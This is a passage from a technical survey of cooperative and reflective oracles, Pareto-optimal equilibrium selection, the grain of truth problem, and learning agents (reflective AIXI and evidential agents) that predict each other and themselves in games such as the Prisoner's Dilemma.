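| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| −3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, player 0 already has the highest possible payoff. In the next three rows, player 0 has to output half the previous player's probability, and the previous player's strategy can't change because it doesn't depend on player 0. So none of these outcomes has a stratified Pareto improvement for player 0. The limit does have one, since player 0 could output 1 with certainty, but the limit is still an almost stratified Pareto optimum for player 0. The same argument works for every other player, starting far enough down the sequence.

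This outcome is odd to accept because everyone gets 0, although any other outcome in F would help some players and hurt nobody. It is also the only outcome that qualifies for all the players. Garrabrant nevertheless thought the weaker condition was natural and the most one could hope for. The players respond continuously to predictions, so they can't react sharply to the difference between 0 and a tiny positive probability. On this view, a test for optimality shouldn't depend on that difference either.

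The weaker condition makes it possible to prove existence for infinitely many players. The proof relies on a property of compact sets. Suppose that a compact set contains a collection of closed sets, meaning sets that include all their own limits. If any finite number of them have a point in common, then all of them do. The argument has three steps:

1. For each player i, let Aᵢ be the set of outcomes in F that are almost stratified Pareto optima for i. Each Aᵢ is closed, because the definition adds all the limits.
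2. For any finite number of players, settling one group at a time gives an outcome with no stratified Pareto improvement for any of them. This outcome belongs to all of their sets.
3. The set F is compact, so some outcome belongs to every Aᵢ at once. It is an almost stratified Pareto optimum for every player.

### From outcomes to oracles

These results select an outcome for one game, but an oracle determines the outcomes of all games together. Garrabrant stopped working on the series because a coauthor planned to turn it into a formal paper. Diffractor continued the research and in 2018 adapted the proof to choose among reflective oracles directly.

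Each reflective oracle gives every player a utility, so we can compare oracles the same way we compare outcomes. The reflective oracles form a compact set, since each is a table of probabilities and any limit of reflective oracles is also a reflective oracle. The argument for infinitely many players then shows that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all players. Diffractor calls such an oracle a *weak cooperative oracle*.

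The infinite chain shows how little this might guarantee, so Diffractor also proved a stronger result for ordinary games. Call a group of players *well-founded* if it is finite and its members ask only about each other and about other well-founded groups. Two players who ask only about each other are the simplest case. The existence theorem is:

There is a reflective oracle that is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all players, and stratified Pareto optimal for every player in a well-founded group.

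Such an oracle is a *strong cooperative oracle*. The proof first collects the oracles that are stratified Pareto optimal for all players in well-founded groups, then repeats the compactness argument using only those. The weaker guarantee therefore applies only to players whose dependencies involve an infinite group or an endless chain. Almost every game that game theorists study has finitely many players and no such dependencies.

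A second theorem is about which outcomes an oracle can produce. The *equilibrium set* contains all the fixed points that the players' algorithms allow. Diffractor's realization theorem states that every point in this set has a reflective oracle that makes the players play it, provided that:

- There are finitely many players, and each has finitely many possible moves.
- The players can ask the oracle about each other and about nobody else.
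- Each player's program stops with probability 1.
- Each player's strategy varies continuously with all the players' probabilities.

Therefore, for every Pareto optimal point of the equilibrium set, some strong cooperative oracle makes the players play that point. Under these conditions, choosing a good fixed point is the same problem as choosing a good oracle.

Diffractor omitted the full proofs because of their length, and sketched a proof of the existence theorem but not of the realization theorem. The construction for two exact matchers shows that the realization theorem holds in that case, without relying on the general proof.

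The theorem resembles Fallenstein and colleagues' result that every Nash equilibrium between best-responders has an oracle that produces it. But the theorem doesn't include that result, because best-responders can violate the continuity condition. In Matching Pennies, for example, player 1 switches from never choosing heads to always choosing heads as player 2's probability of heads passes one half. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* calls continuity by far the least realistic of the theorem's assumptions.

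### A film or a board game

Diffractor illustrates the theorems with a coordination game. Player A would like to see a film and player B would like to stay at home with a board game, but both would prefer to be together. The film is worth something even to someone who goes alone. The payoffs might be as follows, with A's first:

| | B goes to the film | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to the film | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
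| A stays home | 0, 1 | 2, 3 |

Each player does whatever the other is more likely to do, and their probability of going to the film changes rapidly but continuously when the other's is near 0.5. For example, each can pick a random number between 0.45 and 0.55, ask the oracle whether the other's probability of going is above that number, and go if the answer is yes. A player then always stays home if the other's probability is below 0.45 and always goes if it is above 0.55. Between those values, the player's own probability of going rises steadily from 0 to 1.

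There are three fixed points:

| Fixed point | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to the film | 3 | 2 |
| Both play the board game | 2 | 3 |
| Each goes to the film half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With an ordinary reflective oracle, any of these could happen. In the third, the players go to different events half the time, and both do worse than they would if they met at either event. A strong cooperative oracle excludes this outcome, so the players always go to the same event.

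The players coordinate because they use the same oracle, and their code doesn't determine where they go. With some cooperative oracles both go to the film, with others both stay at home, and the definition doesn't favour either kind. Player A prefers the first kind and player B the second, so they still disagree about which oracle to use. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure players could use to narrow their options to a Pareto optimal equilibrium themselves, though a commenter found a flaw in it.

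### What a better oracle can't change

Best-responders can also benefit from a cooperative oracle if their game has several equilibria. In the Stag Hunt from the previous section, two best-responders may both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunt stag three-quarters of the time. Each gets 4 in the first equilibrium and 3 in the other two, so with a strong cooperative oracle they both hunt stag.

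But a cooperative oracle selects an outcome that is Pareto optimal among the fixed points, and there may be much better outcomes that aren't fixed points. For example, when an exact matcher plays Undercutter, the only fixed point is mutual defection.

Researchers also disagree about whether Pareto optimality is the right goal. In the discussion of Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy doubted that a group of good agents should generally be expected to reach a Pareto optimal outcome, and thought it more reasonable to expect a Nash equilibrium. Abram Demski replied that one could still look for an algorithm that reaches Pareto optimal outcomes with other agents that use it. Demski thought that cooperative oracles more or less achieve this for agents that don't learn, but didn't consider them a real solution because they don't account for learning.

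Even for agents that don't learn, the theorems take the agents' algorithms as given. Two best-responders in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect even with a cooperative oracle. Mutual defection is their only equilibrium, so it is trivially Pareto optimal among their equilibria.

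## From the existence theorem to actual play: continuity, dependency and who picks the oracle

Strong cooperative oracles exist, but their existence is not enough for agents to cooperate. The realization theorem, which links oracles to outcomes, covers only players whose strategies vary continuously. The test for who belongs to a game is all or nothing. The players must also somehow all consult the same oracle.

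### Strategies that switch suddenly

The realization theorem excludes the best-responders in Matching Pennies, which switch suddenly at even odds, but it allows close substitutes. Suppose player 1 asks whether player 2's probability of heads is above a random number between 0.45 and 0.55, as in the film example. If that probability is 0.51, player 1 plays heads 60% of the time instead of always, which costs it less than a cent of the dollar on average. If player 2 does the reverse, the only fixed point is still even odds for both.

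Diffractor tried to extend the theorem to exact best-responders and explained in *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* why the natural proof fails. When player 2 plays heads with probability exactly 0.5, every mixture of heads and tails is a best response for player 1. Kakutani's theorem allows a set of responses if the set is convex. But a real program plays one particular mixture, so the proof has to explain where the others come from.

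One possible explanation is that the program might never stop, since a reflective oracle can report almost anything about such a program. Diffractor found this unrealistic, because a player facing a coin toss eventually chooses heads or tails.

The other account is that each mixture comes from a different oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether a fair coin lands heads with probability greater than 0.5, and plays the opposite of the answer. The true probability equals the threshold, so a reflective oracle may answer yes with any probability r. Depending on the oracle, the program can play any mixture, so the set of mixtures it can play is convex.

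Diffractor's counterexample is a program with three moves that can ask this question twice:

1. Ask the question. If the answer is no, play move 3.
2. If it is yes, ask again. Play move 1 if the second answer is yes and move 2 if it is no.

The oracle randomizes separately each time, so the three moves have probabilities r², r(1 − r) and 1 − r.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
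| r = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the two rows above | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| r ≈ 0.79, to match the average on move 1 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |
| r = 0.75, to match the average on move 3 | 56.25% | 18.75% | 25% |

Only r ≈ 0.79 gives the right probability for move 1, and it gives the wrong probabilities for the other two. Therefore no oracle can produce the average, so the set of possible responses is not convex.

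If the set contains only responses that some oracle produces, it isn't convex, so Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply. If we add the missing mixtures to make it convex, the theorem may give a fixed point that no oracle can make the players play.

The missing mixtures can be valuable. Suppose one player gets 1 if the program makes move 1, the other gets 1 if it makes move 3, and neither gets anything from move 2. An even split between moves 1 and 3 would give each player 0.5. With a real oracle, they get r² and 1 − r, which are equal only when r is about 0.62, giving each player about 0.38.

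The counterexample rules out this way of extending the theorem, but Diffractor left open whether continuity is necessary. Best-responders with two actions also switch suddenly between them, yet Fallenstein and colleagues found oracles for all their equilibria. A best-responder of this kind asks the oracle only one question, so its possible responses form a straight line instead of a curve.

### Participants with almost no influence

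A stratified Pareto optimum ignores a jailer who has no moves. A commenter on *Cooperative Oracles* changed the example so that the jailer must choose which of the two prisoners gets an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility.

Each prisoner's payoff now depends on the jailer, so the jailer counts as a full participant. The jailer still loses whatever the prisoners gain in total, regardless of which prisoner gets the extra amount. When the prisoners move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, each gains 1 and the jailer loses 2, so the move is no longer a stratified Pareto improvement. Every outcome with p = q is optimal again, and a cooperative oracle may select mutual defection.

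Garrabrant agreed with the objection and said that the group had not worked out how to deal with it. He thought better notions of dependency were the most interesting direction for future work.

Another commenter suggested measuring how far player j's choice of action, aⱼ, can change player i's payoff:

max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ, taken over aⱼ.

Prisoner 2's choice changes prisoner 1's payoff by 2, while the jailer's changes it by 10⁻¹⁰. The difference is clear here, but a working definition would need more. Multiplying prisoner 1's utilities by ten multiplies both numbers by ten, so the definition has to compare them with something, such as the full range of prisoner 1's payoffs. It also has to account for the fact that a player's influence can vary with what the others do, and that many small influences can add up to a large one.

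It would then have to specify what to do with the result. A cutoff would still treat players just above it completely differently from players just below it. Weighting each player's losses by its influence would avoid this, but the oracle would then have to trade one player's utility against another's, which Pareto optimality doesn't require. The existence proof would also need to change, because it settles one group at a time and relies on a definite answer about whether one group depends on another.

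Measuring influence on payoffs would help with another weakness of the current definition, which considers only the code's oracle queries. If prisoner 1's program queries the oracle about the jailer and ignores the answer, the jailer becomes a participant although nobody's behaviour has changed. A program can also remove a dependency by running another program's code instead of querying the oracle about it, though two programs that depend on each other can't both do this without an infinite regress. Before he stopped working on the *Cooperative Oracles* series, Garrabrant planned a post about alternatives, some based on how the function a program computes depends on other values.

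Another suggestion was to accept an outcome only if no group of players could guarantee themselves a better result, whatever the others did. The two prisoners can guarantee themselves at least 1 each by cooperating, so this test rules out mutual defection despite the jailer's tiny influence. The test is close to what game theorists call the *core*, which can be empty. For example, if three players divide $90 by majority vote, some pair always gets at most $60 in total and could vote itself the whole $90, so every division fails the test.

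### Who chooses the oracle?

Even with a perfect definition of dependency, games like the film game would still have several cooperative oracles. If player A consulted an oracle that sends both players to the film and player B consulted one that keeps both at home, A would go to the film alone and get 1, and B would stay at home alone and get 0. If they had shared either oracle, both would have got at least 2. The theory assumes that the players share an oracle but doesn't explain how they came to share it. If they had to choose one themselves, they would face the original disagreement again.

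*Distributed Cooperation* describes a way for players to narrow down the outcomes themselves. Diffractor wrote it up from an idea that had circulated at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, and extended it from two players with two moves each to any finite number of players and moves. The method starts by dividing the possible outcomes into *cells*. When each player has two moves, it cuts each player's probability range into equal slices, and a cell consists of one slice for each player.

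A player *rules out* a cell if, whichever outcome in the cell the others were going to play, it would respond with something else. No fixed point can then lie in that cell. Each player also ranks the cells by its own payoff at their midpoints. If two cells tie, one that is a Pareto improvement on the other ranks higher.

The players then go through a series of rounds:

1. A random number generator divides the cells that are already ruled out among the players. Each player becomes responsible for keeping its share ruled out.
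2. Each player chooses a new strategy that meets Kakutani's conditions and rules out the cells it is responsible for. It may also rule out some of the remaining cells, but it has to start with the one it ranks lowest and work upwards.
3. If a player can't meet its responsibilities, or nobody can rule out another cell, the generator tries a new division. The procedure ends when one cell is left.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma on a two-by-two grid

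The smallest example cuts each player's probability of cooperating at 0.5. The slices have midpoints of 0.25 and 0.75, which give these payoffs:

| | Player 2 mostly cooperates | Player 2 mostly defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 mostly cooperates | 0.75, 0.75 | −0.25, 1.25 |
| Player 1 mostly defects | 1.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Player 1 must have some acceptable response to anything player 2 does, so it can't rule out both cells in a column. It can't rule out two diagonally opposite cells either, because it would then have no acceptable response if player 2 cooperated with probability exactly 0.5. It can rule out a single cell or a whole row. Likewise, player 2 can rule out a single cell or a whole column.

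In the first round, player 1 rules out its worst cell, at the top right, by mostly defecting if player 2 mostly defects. Player 2 rules out the bottom left cell in the same way. Each would also like to rule out mutual defection, its second-worst cell, but that cell is in the same column as the one player 1 has just ruled out and the same row as the one player 2 has just ruled out.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. If each player stays responsible for the cell it ruled out, neither can remove mutual defection. If one player becomes responsible for both ruled-out cells, it can't meet both responsibilities, because the cells are diagonally opposite.

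The only other division swaps the two cells. Player 1 is now responsible for the bottom left cell, which is in the same row as mutual defection. It can rule out that whole row by mostly cooperating, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can do the same with the right-hand column, which leaves only mutual cooperation. If all four divisions are equally likely, finding the right one takes four attempts on average.

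In the film game, the first round also removes the two cells where the players mostly go to different events. Player A then wants to rule out staying at home, and player B wants to rule out the film. Two of the four divisions work. One lets A rule out staying at home, and the other lets B rule out the film, so the generator in effect tosses a coin to decide where the players go.

Once one cell is left, every fixed point of the players' strategies lies in it. The players no longer need a cooperative oracle, because any reflective oracle will predict an outcome in that cell. They can even use different oracles, since each player would still act within its own slice of the cell. But they must use the same grid and the same random numbers, and know which cells the others have ruled out.

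### Why the procedure never gets stuck

As long as at least two cells remain, some division lets a player rule out another one. The proof starts by choosing one of the remaining cells as a *backup* and dividing up the others, with the players numbered from 1 to n:

1. Player n takes every cell that has a different slice for player n from the backup. Player n − 1 takes every cell that has the same slice for player n but a different one for player n − 1, and so on. Every cell except the backup now belongs to someone.
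2. A player can rule out any of its own cells by moving towards its slice of the backup whenever the outcome is in or near one of them. The size of the move shrinks smoothly to zero with distance, so the strategy is continuous and doesn't rule out other cells.
3. Now take player n's lowest-ranked remaining cell. If another remaining cell has a different slice for player n, make that one the backup. The lowest-ranked cell then belongs to player n, who can rule it out.
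4. If all the remaining cells have the same slice for player n, try player n − 1, and so on. Two different cells must differ in some player's slice, so one of the players can always rule out its lowest-ranked cell.

There are only finitely many divisions, so the generator eventually finds one that works. The players could follow the proof's recipe instead of using random numbers, but the recipe gives the last player the first chance to rule something out. In the film game, player B would always get the outcome it prefers if it came last.

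The final cell is Pareto optimal if we judge every cell by its midpoint. If another cell were a Pareto improvement on it, every player would rank that cell higher, so no player could have ruled it out while the final cell remained.

### Improvements hidden between midpoints

If the cells are small, the payoffs at a midpoint are close to those elsewhere in the cell. But Demski pointed out in the discussion of *Distributed Cooperation* that even a tiny error can hide a large improvement. Suppose three players get (2, 2, 3) at one midpoint and (100, 100, 2.9999999) at another, and an outcome very close to the second midpoint is worth (100, 100, 3).

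That outcome is far better for the first two players than (2, 2, 3) and just as good for player 3. But player 3 does slightly better at the midpoint of the first cell than at the midpoint of the second, so player 3 may rule out the second cell. The first two players then lose 98 each because of an error of a ten-millionth. Making the cells smaller doesn't guarantee a better result, because the new midpoints may also fall slightly short.

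Diffractor accepted the objection and proposed a weaker guarantee. For any margin δ, sufficiently small cells should lead to an outcome close to one where no alternative would make every player better off by more than δ. Small errors can't upset this condition. It also removes the need for the tie-breaking rule, which Demski thought was unlikely to follow from a more general decision theory. Diffractor planned to work on a proof.

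The weaker guarantee still allows the result in Demski's example. Moving from (2, 2, 3) to (100, 100, 3) doesn't help player 3, so it isn't an improvement for every player. It does rule out mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players could gain 1.

### Reasons to follow the procedure

Demski applied the same idea to a different coordination problem in *Contra Common Knowledge* (2023). Alice and Bob want to eat together at whichever of two restaurants their favourite chef is working at that day. Only Alice knows which, and she messages Bob. Each gets 1 if they meet there, 0 for staying at home and −2 for going out without meeting there. Their phones automatically confirm each message, then confirm the confirmation, and so on until one gets lost. Suppose each message or confirmation has a 1% chance of getting lost.

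Alice and Bob each want one more confirmation than the other requires before going out. If each knows the other reasons this way, they keep raising their requirements until neither ever goes out. But if they compare whole policies and rule out the worst ones first, they can settle on going out whenever they have sent or received a message. Alice then averages 0.97 and Bob 0.99, so always staying at home can't be the final result.

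Demski noted that this requires detailed access to each other's reasoning, which may be unrealistic for humans. Software agents might have that access, but they would still need a reason to follow the rules. Demski thought the reasoning for doing so was mostly but not entirely selfish. A rational agent could often gain an advantage by not following them.

In the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma example, player 1 has given up its threat to defect and cooperates 75% of the time whatever happens. If player 2 keeps to the procedure and does the same, it gets 0.75, but it could get 1.5 by always defecting, which would leave player 1 with −0.75. Player 1 is safe only if it knows that player 2 will not return to the part of the grid it has ruled out. Demski suggested designing proof-based agents that could play this elimination game, using Löb's theorem to establish cooperation as FairBot does.

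## Learning agents that predict each other and themselves

Demski criticized cooperative oracles for not accounting for learning. Most of the agents discussed so far start with each other's code and query an oracle about it. A learning agent instead starts with many hypotheses about the other players and narrows them down by watching what happens. With a reflective oracle, such agents can learn to predict each other accurately, but whether they cooperate depends largely on their initial beliefs.

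### AIXI and the grain of truth problem

The standard model of an ideal learner is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program that receives its actions and returns observations and rewards. It gives each possible environment an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward across all the environments.

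No ordinary program can compute AIXI's choices, so AIXI's hypotheses do not include an environment that contains a second AIXI. Two AIXIs that meet may therefore never learn to predict each other.

This is an instance of the *grain of truth problem*. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play a game repeatedly, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and best-responds to it. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

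The condition is hard to meet because the players' strategies depend on their priors. Suppose player 1's best response is missing from player 2's hypotheses. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, and player 2 may then have a new best response that is missing from player 1's hypotheses. Adding that response may change player 1's best response, and so on.

Some small sets of strategies avoid the problem. One example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma contains only versions of grim trigger. Each version cooperates until a particular round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. But a player whose prior includes only these strategies can't consider that its opponent might forgive a defection.

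Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a much larger set:

1. Include every strategy that a program can compute with the oracle's help. One can list all the programs, so a prior can give each strategy positive weight.
2. A program with the oracle can also compute a strategy that represents the mixture of all the others. It does this partly by asking the oracle about its own output.
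3. To best-respond to this mixture, a player only has to compare its actions by asking the oracle. Its strategy is therefore in the set too.

*Reflective AIXI* is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs that use a reflective oracle, so its hypotheses can include other agents like itself. A halting oracle would not be enough, because it can't answer questions about programs that use it.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no large set could work. John Nachbar showed that for games like Matching Pennies, no set of strategies can meet four requirements at once. One requirement is that for every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomizing one would make with noticeable probability. The larger set doesn't meet this requirement. It contains a strategy that asks the oracle about the first program on the list in round 1, the second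 in round 2 and so on, and does the opposite of each answer, so every deterministic program on the list differs from it in at least one round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle. After tiny random changes to the payoffs in Matching Pennies, the two actions almost never have exactly equal value. The players then don't randomize, so they can't both predict each other and respond rationally. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this by considering only a countable set of possibilities, which excludes arbitrary payoff changes. The oracle can also create exact ties, because its answers about programs that never stop are partly arbitrary and affect the players' beliefs.

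### Why accurate prediction doesn't guarantee cooperation

With these beliefs, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any repeated game with computable payoffs, so with probability 1 the players' behaviour eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues also prove a result for players who don't know what game they are in, or even that other players exist. Such players may never discover a better strategy if they think experimenting is too dangerous, so in this result they use *Thompson sampling*. A player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, then updates its beliefs and draws again. Over time, the probability that a player's strategy is within any given margin of a best response approaches 1.

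Neither result guarantees cooperation, because the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has many equilibria. If both players always defect, neither gains by changing. Suppose instead that both play the version of grim trigger that never defects first, and that each values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), while defecting brings 2 now and nothing afterwards, so cooperation is also an equilibrium if γ is at least one half.

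The players' priors help determine which equilibrium they reach. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a player considers only the grim-trigger strategies. If it thinks its opponent has a constant risk h of starting to defect in any given round, it does best to keep cooperating as long as 2γ(1 − h)² > 1, which means h is below about 25%. If it thinks the risk is higher, it defects immediately, and both players then defect forever.

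Thompson sampling doesn't solve this problem. An experiment with defection could set off a grim trigger, after which defecting forever really is the best response. The theorem measures each strategy's performance only from the current point onwards, so it doesn't penalize a player for having ended cooperation.

If the players care only about the current round, they learn to defect even against exact copies of themselves, because they treat a copy's next move as independent of their own.

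### Treating one's own action as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues remove this assumption of independence. Their agents form hypotheses about entire *universes*, each containing both the agent and its environment. An agent learns about its universe from its own actions as well as its observations. To evaluate cooperating, it predicts what the other player will probably do given its own cooperation.

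Within each hypothesis, the players choose their moves independently, given what has happened so far. The moves are linked only because the agent is uncertain which hypothesis is true. If it thinks the other player may be a copy of itself, its own cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate too.

In the main example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. They care only about the current round, so they don't fear retaliation in later rounds. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself and 1 − α to the other having an unrelated policy drawn at random from a given distribution.

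Let c be the agent's current probability that it faces a copy. If it does, cooperating gains 1, because both players cooperate instead of both defecting. If it doesn't, cooperating loses 1, whatever the other player does. The agent therefore cooperates when c is above one half.

The agents always make the same move, which gradually convinces them that they are copies. Let m be the probability that an unrelated policy would have made the same moves so far. By Bayes' rule,

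c = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

The table shows how this might work if α is 20%.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | c | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | defect |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | defect |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | defect |
| 3 | 20% | 56% | cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on, since further matching moves can't reduce c. But if α is too small, they never cooperate. For example, if 10% of unrelated policies would always defect in this situation, m never falls below 0.1. The agents then defect forever unless α is above about 9%.

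### Why simpler worlds contain similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses justifies a large α. If an agent takes n bits to describe, a universe with two different agents of this length takes about 2n bits. A universe with two copies of the same agent takes only slightly more than n, because one can describe the agent once and add that it appears twice. With weights like AIXI's, the universe with two copies gets roughly 2ⁿ times as much weight. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of its universe.

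However, α is the total weight of all universes with copies, and two agents can differ in many more ways than they can be identical. Summing over all the possibilities largely removes n from the comparison. The size of α relative to 1 − α then depends mainly on how many extra bits it takes to specify a copy rather than a separate agent, which depends on the description language. Simplicity therefore makes α positive but doesn't guarantee that it is large enough.

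Simplicity can still help once the agents have played for a while. If two agents keep making the same moves in a complicated pattern, an unrelated policy is very unlikely to have matched by chance, so m soon becomes tiny. Mutual defection is weaker evidence because many unrelated policies would also produce such a simple pattern.

The agents don't have to be exact copies. They might come from the same original model, or have independently found similar solutions to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between a policy π and an environment ν, which may contain other agents, as

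log [w(π, ν) / (w(π)w(ν))],

where w is the agent's prior. This is zero when the agent considers the two unrelated, and positive when it considers them more likely to occur together than by chance. If it is zero for every pair, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner.

### Embedded equilibria

Nash equilibrium doesn't describe these agents well because it assumes that the other players' strategies stay fixed when one player considers deviating. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives.

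In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions are evidence for. Those beliefs must correctly predict what happens, but they can be wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes.

In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also share one account of how their policies depend on each other, and use it to evaluate actions that none of them take. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but not the other way round.

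The convergence theorems require that each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the universe it is in and give positive probability to every finite sequence of actions and observations. The table lists what the agents then converge to.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeated game with known payoffs and visible moves | Approximate subjective embedded equilibrium |
| The same, if all agents also start with the same beliefs | Play close to an approximate embedded equilibrium |
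| General environment with private observations and unknown rewards | Approximate subjective *correlated* embedded equilibrium |

The word "correlated" in the last row reflects the fact that the agents may have had different but related experiences.

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with known payoffs, only two outcomes can be subjective embedded equilibria:

- An agent can't randomize between cooperating and defecting. If it did, its beliefs about the consequences of both actions would have to be correct. It would then know that the other player's move didn't depend on its own, and it would prefer to defect.
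- An agent can't be certain to cooperate while the other is certain to defect. It would get −1, and it knows that defecting always pays at least 0.
- Both agents can cooperate, if each believes that the other would probably have defected if it had defected itself.
- Both can defect, if each believes that cooperating would probably not have been matched.

Beliefs that the agents never test determine which of the last two outcomes occurs. Suppose two cooperating copies tested these beliefs by each defecting 1% of the time, using its own private randomness. Each would find that when it defected, the other still cooperated 99% of the time. Both would conclude that their moves were independent and start to defect.

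Conditioning on an action that has probability zero is also a problem, because it requires dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues solve this by taking the limit of a sequence of beliefs that give the action smaller and smaller positive probabilities. The limit depends on the sequence chosen, so one sequence can support cooperation and another defection. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* takes a related approach to evidential decision theory, using an oracle that answers conditional questions, including questions about itself. Its agent chooses correctly between $5 and $10, the problem in which spurious proofs misled an earlier agent.

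### Can other players exploit these agents?

The agent in the table loses only once to DefectBot. After three rounds of mutual defection, it cooperates in the fourth and gets −1. The difference in moves shows that DefectBot isn't a copy, so the agent defects from then on. Another opponent could imitate a copy for a long time before defecting, but it could still exploit the agent only once.

An agent that also considers imperfect copies can lose more. Suppose its opponent cooperates 60% of the time, and the agent believes that this would fall to 0% if it defected. It expects 0.2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it always cooperates. Its opponent averages 1.4. The agent's belief might be false, but the agent never tests it because it never defects.

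If the agent knows its payoffs, it won't keep following a policy that averages noticeably less than 0. It knows that it can get at least 0 by always defecting, and it eventually predicts its actual payoffs accurately.

This protection disappears when the agent has to learn what rewards its actions bring. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent could cooperate with DefectBot forever because it believes a single defection would lead to catastrophe. Since it never defects, nothing it sees contradicts this belief. Subjective embedded equilibrium therefore rules out very little unless one also restricts the agents' priors or makes the agents explore.

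In this more general setting, even an ordinary Bayesian learner cooperates with its copy if it gives enough probability to the hypothesis that the environment copies its move. The threshold is the same as for the agent that suspects it faces a copy, but the ordinary learner cooperates because of a false belief that its action causes the other player's.

### A predictor that its own hypotheses can consult

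These agents need a grain of truth about themselves as well as about other players. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together, but considers only universes that ordinary programs can generate. Its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour, and it fails to learn after some sequences of actions. Nobody knows whether it would choose such a sequence.

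A reflective oracle solves this problem too. Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a predictor that averages the predictions of many programs. These programs can themselves query whether, after a given history, the predictor gives the next bit a probability above some threshold. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random if the probability is exactly at the threshold.

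Meulemans and colleagues prove that a reflective universal inductor exists for every suitable prior, although there may be more than one. The two constructions have different strengths:

- A reflective oracle can assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never stop, and these affect any predictions based on it. The inductor leaves such programs' missing outputs out of its average.
- Agents with different priors can share a reflective oracle, but all agents that use the same inductor must share its prior.
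- A reflective oracle lets an agent plan indefinitely far ahead. The inductor's programs must limit how many questions they ask before each output, so its agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and then rely on predictions of their own behaviour.

In a forum discussion of Meulemans and colleagues' work, Wyeth placed the inductor halfway between prediction with a reflective oracle and logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

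### Agents that don't trust themselves

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, had independently described a similar evidential agent with a reflective oracle. The agent chooses only its next action and predicts the rest of its behaviour. This can be useful if something might interfere with the agent, such as a room where radiation flips bits in a robot's memory. A robot that assumed it would always carry out its plans would keep entering the room, even if it had misbehaved there before.

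But predicting its own behaviour can also make an agent too cautious. In an example that Wyeth credits to Diffractor, an agent wants to reach another island and could easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim. If the agent isn't sure it would choose to swim, though, it may stay on shore and never learn that it would have.

Meulemans and colleagues face the same difficulty with agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Their proof that these agents converge requires an extra assumption that roughly rules out such cases, and priors based on simplicity don't satisfy it. The assumption is unnecessary if the agents plan further and further ahead over time.

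Wyeth tried to show that an agent does almost as well as possible if it is nearly certain that it will keep making decisions the same way. Wyeth later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Cooperative oracles might repair the proof. Wyeth also expected games between copies to need a cooperative oracle, but had not studied such games.

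Wyeth found that with a reflective oracle, an agent that predicts itself and its environment together can learn whatever an agent that predicts them separately can, and vice versa, because the two methods' probabilities for any history differ by at most a constant factor. The choice of method mainly affects what the agent believes at the start, which matters when cooperation depends on beliefs the agent never tests.

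### How this differs from FDT and UDT

These agents address one problem that FDT leaves open. An agent that predicts itself can learn which players resemble it without seeing their code or having a graph of what depends on what, so a designer doesn't need to mark which players are copies.

However, the agent learns only that the players' choices are correlated. Unlike an FDT agent, it treats a strong enough correlation as a reason to cooperate even if the players don't compute the same function. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly because it allows cooperation and partly because current AI systems also learn conditional probabilities. They set FDT aside as hard to formalize in their setting.

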